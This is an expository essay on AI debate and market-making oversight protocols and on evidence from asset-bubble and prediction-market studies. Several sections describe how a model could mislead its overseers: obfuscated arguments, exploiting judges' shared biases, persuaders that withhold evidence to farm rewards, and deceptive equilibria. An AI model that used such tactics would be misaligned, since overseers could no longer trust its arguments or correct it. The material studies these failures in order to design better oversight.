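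Following a single line of argument can settle questions far too large for the judge to check directly. For example, there are 172 prime numbers below 1,024, but Alice claims there are 173. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and says 97 below 512 and 76 above. The true number above 512 is 75, so Bob challenges that half. Alice must then split it in two, and so on. After ten rounds they are arguing about one number, perhaps 1,003, which Alice has to call prime. The judge finds that it equals 17 × 59, and Bob wins. For a million numbers, the debate would take twenty rounds.

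### What the complexity results promise

Irving and colleagues describe this power using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need. They model the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can solve only fairly easy problems alone. By judging a debate between perfect players, it can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if this takes exponentially long. PSPACE includes perfect play in many board games that limit the number of moves.

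The judge may not have to read much, either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that every problem debate can decide has a version of debate in which the number of places the judge checks in the transcript grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Doubling that length adds only a fixed number of places.

The PSPACE theorem makes two generous assumptions. It lets the designer choose a suitable judge for each problem, so it doesn't show that any actual person is a good enough judge. Irving and colleagues treat whether people are good enough as an empirical question, and worry that no argument may change the mind of a judge who already believes a false statement. The theorem also gives the debaters unlimited computing power. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning, since real debaters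 have to learn how to debate.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Limited computing power turned out to matter a great deal. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that in debates they ran between people, dishonest debaters could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the mistake. They call these obfuscated arguments.

RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is a simple example. Fast tests show that it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody has published its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it has no such factors. She picks a number X and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. Bob knows that one of these statements is false but can't tell which, so he has to guess. Alice then splits the half he picks in the same way. The smaller factor is one of roughly 2^1024 candidates, so Bob would have to guess right about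 a thousand times in a row.

Bob could instead explain why the fast test is reliable. But that is also a long argument, and Alice can respond that it must contain a mistake, though she can't say where. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, one debater who trusts it, and another who doesn't but can't point to an error. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to fool a judge, because the judge could learn that factoring is much harder than checking a proof. They were more troubled by debates about physics, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying.

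In their recipe, the debater defends a wrong answer by picking a supporting claim that would be true if the answer were right and has about a 50 percent chance of being true anyway. She then repeats this step. If she makes ten such claims and they are independent, the chance that all ten are true is less than one in a thousand, but each one sounds like a step in an honest argument.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust a long argument only if debaters could find its flaws by checking steps at random, either because it has few enough steps or because its conclusion would still hold despite a few errors. In complexity terms, debaters with polynomial computing power can establish only claims in MA, the class of claims with a proof that a randomised program can check in polynomial time. This guarantee is much weaker than one covering all of PSPACE. The restriction also excludes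 much of what experts know, since an expert can be justifiably 90 percent sure of something without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check.

### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid hidden flaws by making one debater write out every step of the argument. The other debater points to a step he considers wrong, and the judge checks that step. For example, a model might draft a long contract, and a person would read only a small, fixed number of its sentences. The honest side can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The method requires a complete argument that careful people could have checked from beginning to end.

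Human judgment also varies, so the protocol has a version in which each judgment is right only with some probability. This version needs a stability condition: if the probability of every judgment shifts by at most ε, the probability of the conclusion may shift by at most K × ε, for a fixed number K. The judge then has to sample many opinions on the disputed step. With K = 1, the protocol as restated by Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, requires roughly 20 million opinions. The point of the theorem is that this number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, and a practical design could presumably use far fewer.

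In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob gives each a probability instead of having to find the mistake. Alice then picks one whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claim she picked, until a person judges the last one. Alice earns more the further off Bob was, provided she got the direction right.

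Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives every step a 99 percent chance of being true. If Alice picks a step and says 99 percent is too low, she gains 0.01 when the step is true, which happens 99 times in 100, and loses 0.99 when it is false. Her average gain is zero, so obfuscation no longer gives her an advantage.

But Bob can treat an honest argument the same way. If all 100 steps are true, his 99 percent estimate for each is almost right, yet he can still say that the argument as a whole probably fails. So Alice can win only with arguments whose conclusions don't depend on small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of changing.

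They illustrate this with a drug that two thirds of all studies support. A quarter of the supportive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. A 1 percent chance of error in each study then means at most a 4 percent chance of error in the conclusion. For the argument with 100 steps that must all be true, ρ is 100, so the same 1 percent could mean a chance of error as high as 100 percent.

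If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the claim even when it is true and both debaters know it. Rejecting a safe plan is usually less harmful than accepting a dangerous one. A bigger problem is that the guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. Another is that the bound on Bob's computing grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims at each step, so ten claims bring a factor of about a billion. The 2026 revision corrects an error in the first proof's definition of stability.

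*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improves on several of these points. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick one of its smaller claims to debate further. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her claim, but at most half do. At least a quarter of the papers she counts as supportive must then be wrong, so Bob has at least a 25 percent chance of catching her by picking one of them at random. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single error could overturn the result and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so he objects that the argument is too sensitive.

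Over five rounds with ρ equal to 4, his chance of catching a lie is at least one in 4^5, or 1,024. By comparison, an exhaustive search with 99 papers in each round would cover 99^5 claims, or about 9.5 billion. Honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every individual question. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box, asking for verdicts without using any knowledge of how people reach them.

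### What someone has to check at the end

All these protocols shrink a large dispute to a small one and then ask a person to settle it.

| Protocol | What an honest debater must be able to do | What the judge settles |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Find the flaw in any false argument, at any computing cost | One small claim, such as whether 1,003 is prime |
| Doubly efficient debate | Write out or check a complete argument | One disputed step |
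| Prover-estimator debate | Support a true claim with an argument that survives small errors | One small claim, as a test of Bob's probability |
| Sensitivity debate | The same, or sample a false argument for errors | One small claim that Bob selected |

A debate about the laboratory's research plan would end in many kinds of claim. Some are easy to check, such as whether an inspection of the AI system's logs on a certain date found a fault, but others are predictions that nobody can check, such as whether the system's successors will still be honest in twenty years. Irving and colleagues remark that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. The betting game for claims that no finite check can decide also needs to end in a fact, so it has the same weakness.

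Their remedy is to let debaters plead ignorance. The judge should reward a debater who says that nobody can answer the question and successfully defends that claim against an opponent. Suppose the question is who wins a board game, and the debate has room for only 100 moves. Alice can say the game will take longer than that. Bob then plays to win quickly while Alice delays, and if he hasn't won after 100 moves, she has defended her claim. For the research plan, "the evidence doesn't settle this" would be a sound verdict, and more useful than a price of 0.50 that nobody has a reason to correct. But the balance is hard to get right. If debaters can always win by pleading ignorance, debate is useless, and the designers may not notice when a debater pleads ignorance too readily on a particular question.

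Value judgments raise a different problem. Suppose the debaters agree that the plan would bring large benefits but has a 2 percent chance of causing serious harm, and the last question is whether that risk is acceptable. The theorems represent human judgment as an oracle, a source that answers every question put to it, and define the correct result by its answers. A cautious panel might reject a risk that a bold one would accept, so debate could reach opposite verdicts on the same plan, and both would be correct under this definition. The theorems then guarantee only consistency, meaning that the verdict follows from the panel's own answers to the smaller questions.

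Even this requires the panel to have settled answers. A standard oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, and an oracle for uncertain judgment gives each answer with a fixed probability. But people's moral judgments can change with the wording of a question, and in these protocols the debaters write the smaller questions. Barnes and Christiano ask judges which of two answers is better instead of whether a claim is true. This avoids some puzzles about ambiguous claims but leaves the judge to decide what "better" means.

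Stability doesn't help if judges share a bias. Suppose only a third of the studies of a drug really support it. Judges who misread 10 percent of studies at random would count about 37 percent as supportive and still correctly conclude that most do not support it. But if they wrongly accept every study from one famous laboratory, and those studies make up another quarter of the total, they will count 58 percent. A debater has an incentive to find such weaknesses. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls this judge hacking, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems their protocol leaves open.

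### Market making, step by step

The judge picks a winner in debate but states a belief in Hubinger's proposal, *AI safety via market making*. One model (here called the predictor) learns to forecast that belief, while another (the persuader) looks for whatever will move the forecast the most. A run on the claim "the plan is safe" might go as follows.

1. The predictor begins at 0.50.
2. The persuader shows that an audit found no faults. The predictor moves to 0.80, and the persuader earns the difference, 0.30.
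3. The persuader shows that the developers trained the system on the same audit questions. The predictor drops to 0.35, and the persuader earns 0.45.
4. The persuader shows that the system did almost as well on new questions. The predictor rises to 0.60, and the persuader earns 0.25.
5. Nothing else the persuader can find moves the prediction, so the run stops. The person reads all three arguments and puts the probability at 0.60.

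Training then penalises each of the predictor's forecasts p by −[0.60 × ln p + 0.40 × ln(1 − p)]. The penalty is 0.69 for the opening forecast of 0.50, 0.78 for 0.80, 0.80 for 0.35 and 0.67 for 0.60. Because 0.60 has the lowest penalty, the predictor should learn over many runs to forecast 0.60 at the start. The audit result then no longer changes its forecast, which already accounts for the reply. At that point the developers discard the persuader and use the predictor to answer questions.

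Market making resembles a prediction market whose traders can influence the event they bet on. If YES costs 50 cents and a trader can raise the chance of the event to 80 percent, she buys YES and then raises it. If the price is stable while such traders are active, none of them has a profitable way left to change the outcome. In market making, the event is the person's final opinion, and the persuader influences it with arguments. A stable prediction should therefore be the opinion that no argument from the persuader could change.

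The persuader must optimize only for its next reward. A persuader that planned ahead could hold back some evidence, push the forecast up and down several times, and collect a reward for each swing. Hubinger calls the required short-sightedness myopia and proposes using the predictor to help check for it. Developers can also save a copy of the persuader with each argument, so that later versions can query that copy and expose a lie.

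### Predictions that never settle, or settle in the wrong place

Unlike debate, market making ends only when the predictions stop changing, and a commenter on the proposal doubted that they always would. Suppose 530 of 1,000 coins show heads. A person estimates the number of heads by looking at ten coins, one at a time, and counting each unseen coin as half a head. If the predictor always gave the same final answer, the persuader would earn nothing. The persuader could do better by revealing coins at random, because each one moves the person's estimate by half a head in a direction the predictor can't foresee. The predictions might therefore keep changing until there are no coins left to reveal.

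Hubinger replied that this strategy works only if the persuader takes into account how its own habits shape the predictor's forecasts, which a properly myopic model would not do. The commenter doubted that the proposed training would produce such a model. The example also shows a second difficulty. Even if all ten coins show heads, the person's final estimate is 10 + 990/2 = 505, so a predictor that forecasts her perfectly will never output 530.

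The same commenter compared the power of market making and debate. In debate, the halving trick used for the primes lets a judge who can add only two numbers at a time settle a dispute about the sum of 1,024 numbers after ten rounds. In market making, the person has to reach the answer herself, which would take 1,023 additions. Hubinger suggested letting the persuader cite the predictor's answers for the two halves. If those are right, the person has to check only one addition.

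But predictions that rest on other predictions can support one another in a circle. The predictor might output that 2 + 5 = 8 because 8 − 5 = 2, and that 8 − 5 = 2 because 2 + 5 = 8. Both answers are wrong but stable. Hubinger proposed that people accept only arguments that appeal to simpler cases. That works for sums, but it is often unclear which of two claims about a research plan is simpler. Debate handles this better because an opponent can point out a short circular argument, and Barnes and Christiano deduct a little from debaters' scores when they pursue a claim further, so arguing in circles loses points.

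A prediction can also become stable because the person stops thinking. One commenter imagined an opening argument that changes the person's mind and persuades them not to read any others. Later arguments would then have no effect, and the procedure would treat this as the end of reflection.

Hubinger accepts that there may be "deceptive equilibria", in which false arguments convince people more than true ones, and hopes that questioning the persuader will prevent many of them. Hubinger also thinks, though not strongly, that market making probably does somewhat better than debate here, because the persuader can argue for any position, not just the two the debaters chose. Neither reply covers a false argument that the persuader itself believes, or one whose refutation the person can't follow.

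Some questions may take too long to settle. Another commenter asked what answer the method would have produced if someone in 1690 had asked whether liberal democracy was a good idea. People still disagree about this after more than three centuries of argument. If the training questions all settle within an hour, nobody knows whether the predictor would forecast the result of centuries of reflection or only of the first hour. Hubinger said that this depends on how neural networks generalise, and that current methods scaled up would probably produce a model that deceives its users. On this view, market making describes a good target for training but doesn't solve the problem of reaching it.

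### Paying for information by what it is finally worth

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh extend market making from forecasts to any decision that information could improve. They start from the premise that paying for immediate persuasion rewards people for leaving things out. Suppose an overseer puts the chance that an AI system will fail its next audit at 0.1, and a model has access to two facts. The first, that an inspector has reported a fault, would raise the overseer's estimate to 0.4. The second, that this inspector often raises false alarms, would then lower it to 0.2.

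If the overseer scores forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, she can calculate how much each message seems to have helped. After hearing only about the fault, she thinks her expected score has improved by

0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) = 0.31

After hearing both facts, she estimates the improvement at only 0.04. If she rewards a model immediately, it will mention the fault and leave out the inspector.

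The remedy is to wait until every model has had a chance to add something, and then judge all the messages by her final belief. If another model tells her about the inspector, she ends at 0.2. By that standard, moving from 0.1 to 0.4 was worth

0.2 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.6/0.9) = −0.05

and the correction from 0.4 to 0.2 was worth 0.09. The model that told half the story loses and the one that corrected it gains. A model that gave both facts at once would have earned 0.04, so it does best to tell the whole story at the start. The payments don't require anyone to see the audit result, only the overseer's final opinion.

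Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that in equilibrium the first model gives a message that no later model can profitably add to, and the others stay silent. Of these messages, it chooses the one that looks most valuable to the overseer. The result requires that the number of models have no fixed limit. Otherwise the models could collude to raise their total reward without the risk that another model would expose them.

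They apply similar reasoning to markets where people buy information. A buyer can't judge a piece of information before seeing it, and has no reason to pay for it afterwards. An earlier design solves this by sending an AI agent to read what is on offer and bring back only what it buys. But a one-sided report can mislead the agent too. The recursive inspection protocol therefore lets the agent return to the market for information about that information, and so on to a chosen depth.

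The agent also has to remember what it learns. In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's example, someone can eat raw legumes, boiled legumes or rice. One seller offers the fact that legumes are toxic, and another offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If the agent uses the second fact only to decide whether the first is worth buying, and then forgets it, the buyer learns that legumes are toxic and settles for rice, although boiled legumes would have been better. They prove that a buyer who doesn't yet know what the sellers will offer should expect to do at least as well with their protocol as with any other that uses only purchased information.

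The guarantee holds in expectation, so the buyer may still make a bad decision in a particular case. It also suits facts that sellers already have, not answers that an AI model must put effort into working out. For training, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use the delayed payments instead, and they acknowledge that these can fail if a true argument takes too much effort to defend. Their theory also assumes that the overseer updates her beliefs perfectly, starts from the same beliefs as the models, and can correctly assess what their messages mean. A real reader who was slow to accept corrections might stay at 0.4 after learning about the inspector, and the model that told half the story would then keep its reward.

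### Belief after reflection and truth

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call their target extrapolated volition, which is what the overseer would choose if she knew everything the AI knows. This can differ from the truth because the AI may lack evidence. If every test the AI has seen contains the same flaw, an overseer with all its knowledge would still be wrong about the system, though her belief would match the best available evidence.

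Market making has a less demanding aim, which is to find the opinion a real person holds once no further argument would change it. The order of the arguments makes no difference to a perfect reasoner with all the evidence, but it can affect a real reviewer. The same reviewer might settle at 0.70 after seeing the clean audit first, or at 0.40 after seeing a whistleblower's complaint first. If no further argument would change either opinion, both count as the end of reflection, and the persuader determines which one the reviewer reaches by choosing the opening argument.

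A correct verdict doesn't remove this influence. Holland and colleagues note that debaters can often win with any of several sets of true statements, so they can choose one that also shapes the judge's beliefs about other matters. An overseer might correctly conclude that a plan passed its audits but still place too much confidence in the company that wrote it.

How much the difference matters depends on the question. If the overseer wants to know whether a risk is worth taking, there may be no better standard than what she would think after hearing every argument, so a forecast of that opinion is close to what she needs. But whether an AI system is hiding a fault doesn't depend on what she believes. A laboratory could therefore use a judge's considered opinion for the value judgments in its research plan, and pay for audits, inspections and experiments to check the factual claims.

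## Whether prices hold to value when traders are paid only by resale

If no judge rules on a claim and no audit bears on it, traders can earn money only by selling to later traders. Srinivasan and colleagues expect early forecasts to stay honest in this case because later traders will know more, but Harrison and Kreps expect traders to pay more for a share than it is worth to anyone who has to keep it. The first point in dispute is whether a payoff that today's traders will never collect can still determine the price they pay.

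In theory, backward induction can hold prices to value. Suppose a share pays 175 points after period 15. A buyer in period 15 will pay up to 175 points, so a buyer in period 14 can expect to resell at 175 and will pay the same, and so on back to period 1. This works only if someone collects the payout at the end and each trader trusts later traders to reason the same way.

### Leaving with a price instead of a dividend

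Hirota and Sunder (2007), in *Price Bubbles Sans Dividend Anchors*, ran 11 laboratory stock markets to see what happens when no trader expects to collect a dividend. In five of them, investors who held shares to the end received a dividend. In the other six, the rules promised a dividend after period 30, but participants could tell from the time left that the session would stop well before then. When it stopped, the experimenters bought back each share at the average next-period price forecast by a separate group of participants, who were not allowed to trade.

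In the five markets with a dividend, prices generally converged to the value that backward induction implies, with two exceptions. In one market, the price reached 320 points, although everyone knew no dividend could exceed 300. Hirota and Sunder suspect that some participants had misunderstood the instructions, and one of them later sold shares for a single point because he had forgotten about the dividend. In another, the price fell below the dividend value of 175 in period 15, when one of the forecasters broke the rules and made 14 of the 17 trades, all of them sales.

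In the six markets without a collector, prices lost any fixed relation to the dividend. Some rose rapidly, others stayed fairly steady at the wrong level, and one fell below the dividend value. Investors in one market earned an average of $138 each for three hours. Hirota and Sunder (2002) reported in *Stock Market as a 'Beauty Contest'*, an earlier version of the study, that forecasts of the next price followed past prices or their trend.

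To save money after that $138 bill, Hirota and Sunder paid participants in the last four of these six markets according to how they did relative to one another. This complicates the comparison because it may have encouraged gambling. But the expensive market came before the change, so the new pay rule can't be the whole explanation.

An additional session had two stocks, with promised dividends of 75 and 120 points. Their prices started between 200 and 400, reached 1,600 to 2,000 in period 4, and then stayed between 1,000 and 1,200 until the experimenters stopped the session in period 18. Even the stock with the larger dividend cost more than eight times what it would have paid. The two prices tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.69. The stock with the larger dividend cost 86 points more on average, but the prices were so noisy that this could easily be chance. The session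 therefore gives very little evidence that a market would rank two research plans correctly when the level of its prices means nothing.

A participant who pays 1,000 points for a share is not making a mistake if the experimenters will buy it back for 1,000. Hirota and Sunder do not call the predicted price a fundamental value, because it depends on how the people predicting and trading behave. Smarter traders would not have known where to start the backward induction either, since nobody expected the dividend to arrive.

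The urn experiments of Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams had better results, although those markets also paid traders according to a price. Traders in them were estimating a proportion, and fresh draws from the urn kept giving them evidence about it. Here, the only fact traders had was a dividend that nobody would collect, so they had less reason to expect one another to use it.

### How many patient traders a market needs

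*Speculation and Price Indeterminacy in Financial Markets* (Hirota, Huber and colleagues, 2020) combined speculators, who could profit only from price changes, with investors at the end of the chain who collected dividends. When only speculators were trading, prices were more volatile and further from value. The error also grew with the number of resales left before maturity, so backward induction worked less well over longer chains, even though someone was going to collect at the end.

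Speculators pushed prices above value when the experimenters had supplied plenty of cash, and below it when cash was scarce. This fits one of the earlier markets, where a single investor made 15 of the 30 purchases in the period when the price began to rise sharply. That investor's cash fell from 11,966 points to 1,353.

The closest evidence on how many traders must collect an asset's payouts to keep its price near its value comes from *Are Long-Horizon Expectations (De-)Stabilizing?*, by Evans, Hommes and colleagues. They varied how far ahead people had to look rather than who collected the payouts. They told 240 participants, in groups of ten, that they were trading chickens that lay a fixed number of eggs each period. In every period there was a 5 percent chance that avian flu would kill all the chickens, so a chicken that lays two eggs a period is worth 2 × 0.95/0.05 = 38 eggs. Participants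 only forecast prices, and a computer made the trades that best suited each forecast. Some forecast the next period's price, and others the average price over the next ten periods.

Prices in this market depend partly on people's forecasts. If everyone looks one period ahead and forecasts a price 100 eggs too high, the price will be 95 eggs too high. If everyone looks ten periods ahead and makes the same error, the formula in the paper gives a price about 75 eggs too high, because the eggs laid in the meantime matter more. If people keep forecasting whatever the last price was, an error of 100 eggs shrinks to 60 after ten periods when they look one period ahead, and to about 5 when they look ten periods ahead.

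| Participants looking ten periods ahead | Price error if all forecasts are 100 too high | Markets where the price ended significantly closer to value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | Fewer than half |
| 30 percent | 86 | Fewer than two thirds |
| 50 percent | 82 | Most |
| All | 75 | All but one |

When 30 percent of the forecasters in a market were long-range, errors and volatility were significantly lower than with none, though prices often still didn't converge. Markets where half were long-range did about as well as markets where all were. In the markets with none, some prices reached several times the fundamental value before crashing, and repeating the market with the same people didn't help.

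Short-range forecasters agreed with one another more closely, but this was a bad sign, since more than half of them made forecasts consistent with chasing the latest trend. Evans and colleagues argue that the long-range forecasters disagreed too much to settle together on a wrong price. But the asset in their experiment was a chicken that laid eggs throughout, so even short-range forecasters could base its value on more than resale. The 50 percent figure is therefore a guide to markets with regular payments. A market on an open question would probably need a larger share of long-range forecasters, if they helped there at all.

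Uncertainty about when trading will stop doesn't have to produce high prices. In *Experimental Asset Markets with An Indefinite Horizon*, Duffy, Jiang and Xie (2019) found that assets with no fixed end date traded on average more than 40 percent below their value to someone indifferent to risk. Uncertainty about the end date made no significant difference.

Regular dividends aren't necessary for a bubble either. Most bubble experiments had paid one after every trading day. Oechssler, Schmidt and Schnedler removed these payments in *Asset Bubbles without Dividends* (2007), and bubbles still occurred. The possibility that some traders had inside information was crucial. Letting participants communicate made bubbles less likely, which surprised the experimenters. Their revised paper, *On the Ingredients for Bubble Formation* (2007), also reports "mirages", in which traders react to information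 that nobody has. A market on the laboratory's research plan could easily produce mirages, since outsiders will suspect that any large order comes from someone who has seen the system's logs.

### Homes that outlast their owners

Housing markets have existed for centuries, while laboratory participants have only a few hours to learn an unfamiliar game. Some homes also come with payoffs that no living buyer will see. In the United Kingdom and Singapore, people can buy a freehold, which lasts forever, or a lease, which returns the property to the freeholder when it ends. Some leases have more than 700 years left.

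In 2016 the economists Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori and Johannes Stroebel used the difference between leases and freeholds to look for rational bubbles. A lease has a final date, so its price can't include a rational bubble, but a freehold's price could.

Without a bubble, a freehold should cost almost the same as a 700-year lease on a similar home. Suppose buyers discount future rents, after allowing for their growth, at 2 percent a year, which means dividing by 1.02 for each year of waiting. The rents from year 700 onwards are then worth less than a millionth of the freehold, or 29 pence on a £300,000 home. But if bubbles made up a tenth of freehold prices, the freehold would cost about £30,000 more than the lease.

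Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel compared similar homes in similar places and found no such gap, even in periods when many people thought housing was in a bubble. This is good evidence against the most pessimistic view, that any asset without a final date will have a price not backed by any underlying value. But it doesn't rule out the kind of premium Harrison and Kreps describe. A buyer who hopes to resell to an optimist in five years will pay extra for either a freehold or a 700-year lease, so the premium would cancel out in the comparison.

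Shorter leases provide more direct support for the optimists. In related work, the same economists found that homes on 100-year leases sold for more than 10 percent less than comparable freeholds. At the 2 percent rate above, the rents after year 100 make up 14 percent of a freehold's value, so a discount of this size is about right. Hardly anyone who buys a home will still own it in 100 years. They care because the next buyer will have a 90-year lease and the one after that an 80-year lease, which is backward induction in practice. (English buyers also have a nearer reason to care, since extending a lease costs more as it runs down.)

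So value can pass through many resales. But homeowners can also live in their homes or rent them out, and at the same 2 percent rate, 86 percent of a freehold's value comes from the first century. Buyers can also compare thousands of similar homes with different leases. A claim like "The plan is safe" gives its holder no use or income before resale, and traders have no similar claims to compare it with.

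### Worthless contracts that changed hands daily

The Chinese put warrants that Werner reviews had a final date and a value that anyone could calculate, yet their prices did not match that value. Wei Xiong and Jialin Yu studied them in a 2011 paper, *The Chinese Warrants Bubble*. A put warrant that gives the right to sell a share for 5 yuan is nearly worthless when the share trades at 50, because the share would have to fall by more than 90 percent before the warrant expired for that right to be worth using. More than a dozen of the warrants became nearly worthless in this way, yet each one changed hands more than three times a day on average.

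A cap on the payoff did not prevent overpricing. A put warrant can never pay more than its exercise price, just as a YES share can never pay more than a dollar. Xiong and Yu found that overpricing was smaller when more copies of a warrant were in circulation, so supply did seem to matter. As an exception to the ban on short selling, the Shanghai exchange let approved brokers create extra copies of some warrants.

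Anyone can create shares on a prediction exchange, which should help keep prices close to value, but only if the question resolves. A broker who issued a worthless warrant for 1 yuan could keep the yuan once the warrant expired, but a trader who creates a pair of YES and NO shares on a question that never resolves, then sells the YES share, has no expiry date to wait for.

*Speculating on Higher Order Beliefs* draws on more than twenty years of surveys about the American stock market, in which investors described what they thought other investors believed. These beliefs often gave them a reason to buy into a market they considered overvalued. In the model that accompanies the surveys, some speculators wrongly believe that less sophisticated investors are driving prices.

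Trading on other people's opinions can steady a price. *Beliefs Aggregation and Return Predictability* (Kyle, Obizhaeva and Wang, 2023) models traders who disagree about whose information is more precise and can foresee how that disagreement will change. Their short-term speculation dampens price fluctuations. But they also trade on the asset's long-term value, which a claim that never resolves may not offer them.

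### Futures that never expire

Cryptocurrency exchanges keep the price of some contracts close to the market price of an asset without a final payoff. An ordinary futures contract fixes a price for a trade on a later date, and the contract's trading price has to match the market on that date. A perpetual future has no such date, so buyers make regular payments to sellers when the contract trades above the outside price of an asset such as bitcoin, and sellers pay buyers when it trades below. Many exchanges schedule these payments every eight hours.

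Suppose bitcoin stays at $100,000, the contract trades at $101,000, and the exchange charges buyers the whole gap once a day. A buyer pays $1,000 on the first day, so the contract has to reach $102,000 for her to break even. The next payment is $2,000, so the contract has to reach $104,000. For her to keep breaking even, the gap must double every day, passing $1 million after ten days. Nobody can sensibly expect that, so traders sell as soon as a noticeable gap opens.

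The economist Robert Shiller proposed perpetual futures in the early 1990s for assets such as housing, whose prices are hard to observe. In his version, the buyer receives a yearly payment based on an index of income, such as rent, and pays interest on the contract's price. If the rent is $4,000 and the interest rate is 4 percent, the two payments cancel when the contract trades at $100,000. At $150,000, the buyer pays a net $2,000 a year.

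This does much less to hold the price to value. The buyer breaks even if the $50,000 excess grows by only 4 percent a year, the growth rate of an ordinary rational bubble. An exchange that can observe the right price can make any departure from it arbitrarily expensive, but one that can observe only income can charge no more than the interest on the difference.

For "the plan is safe" there is neither a price to observe nor any rent. An exchange that used the contract's own price would always find a gap of zero and charge nothing. It could use a judge's published score instead. Suppose the judge scores the plan every month, and the exchange transfers 10 percent of the gap between score and price from one side to the other. The score is now 0.80, but traders expect it to drop to 0.40 after a year and stay there. Ignoring interest, the contract should trade at

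0.80 × (1 − 1.1^(−12)) + 0.40 × 1.1^(−12) = 0.67

Traders now have a reason to study the plan, because they can profit without waiting for it to resolve or finding a more optimistic buyer. But they are forecasting the judge's future scores, so if the judge will never notice a fault, traders who know about it have nothing to gain from selling. A score based on audits and inspections would be a better reference than a general opinion, as long as nobody treats passing them as proof of safety.

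### Capped shares and automated traders

Prediction markets differ from the laboratory markets in ways that limit mispricing. A YES share never sells for more than a dollar, the most it could pay, so it can't cost eight times that amount. Extra cash should also matter less. On an exchange such as Polymarket, each new dollar can create one YES share and one NO share, so more money doesn't favour either side unless the people bringing it do.

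The one-dollar cap on prices gives less protection to a laboratory that approves plans priced above 70 cents. A share worth 10 cents to anyone who must keep it can still trade at 75 cents, which is below the cap but high enough for the laboratory to approve the plan.

Automated traders might do better than people at backward induction. If the chain of resales ends with a collector, a program can reason back through a hundred resales as easily as two, so the errors that grew with each transfer in the experiment by Hirota and colleagues may reflect human limits. Automated traders lose that advantage when the chain has no end, as in the six markets without a collector.

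Programs may also forecast badly from past prices. In the chicken markets, a computer already did all the trading, and it traded well given people's forecasts, but those forecasts were bad. Evans and colleagues then replaced the people in one market with a simple rule that forecasts the next price by adding 30 percent of the latest change to the last price. The rule alone produced a boom and crash much like the original one.

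Training programs to forecast accurately wouldn't necessarily correct this. Suppose a chicken is worth 100 eggs and everyone who looks one period ahead forecasts a price of 200. The price will be 195. The forecast is off by only 5 eggs, although the price is 95 eggs too high, so a program trained on its forecasting errors would have little to correct. Paying some programs for forecasts over ten periods would help, because the same forecast would then miss by about 25 eggs. But if a claim pays nothing along the way and never resolves, traders who all forecast the same steady price can be exactly right whatever that price is, leaving no forecasting error for training to correct.

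## How real markets price remote and unanswerable questions

In laboratory markets, prices lost any fixed relation to value once traders expected only to resell. Exchanges such as Polymarket eventually pay out, but on remote questions traders may wait months or years. If a distant payout is enough to guide prices, they should stay informative and differ from the true chances only by the cost of waiting for the money. However, Page and Clemen (2013) concluded in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* that a market on an event a year or more away would either fail to produce a price or produce a biased one. Later evidence suggests that long-dated prices carry information but understate the favourite's chances, and that the interest traders lose while they wait explains only part of this bias.

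### Accuracy as the settlement date recedes

Page and Clemen examined 512,612 trades in 1,787 markets on Intrade, a now-closed online exchange. The markets lasted between four weeks and 21 months. Contracts that traded at 20 cents paid out 15 percent of the time, and those at 80 cents paid out 87 percent, so prices were too close to 50 cents. In political markets the figures were 11 and 93 percent. The bias was stronger when more than 100 days remained.

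Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, studied 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. For each group of trades, Le fits the formula

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the price

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If a is 0 and b is 1, the price equals the probability. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50 cents. On Kalshi, b averages 0.99 in the hour before a contract closes and 1.32 when more than a month remains. The table converts Le's values of b into the chance that a 70-cent contract pays out, with a set to 0.

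| Subject | Last hour | One to two days left | More than a month left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 76% | 78% | 81% |
| Sports | 72% | 71% | 81% |
| Cryptocurrency prices | 70% | 74% | 76% |
| Finance | 69% | 67% | 73% |
| Weather | 64% | 69% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 67% | 67% | 69% |

The bias grows unevenly. Political prices are too close to 50 cents even in the last hour, while entertainment prices are about right more than a month ahead. Le estimates that roughly half of the variation in b is noise, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single entry.

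*Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) also finds that the accuracy of sports prices depends on the time left, and that bets combining several games cost more than the prices of the separate bets imply. A market could therefore misprice a chain of claims, such as "the plan passes all five audits", even if it priced each claim correctly.

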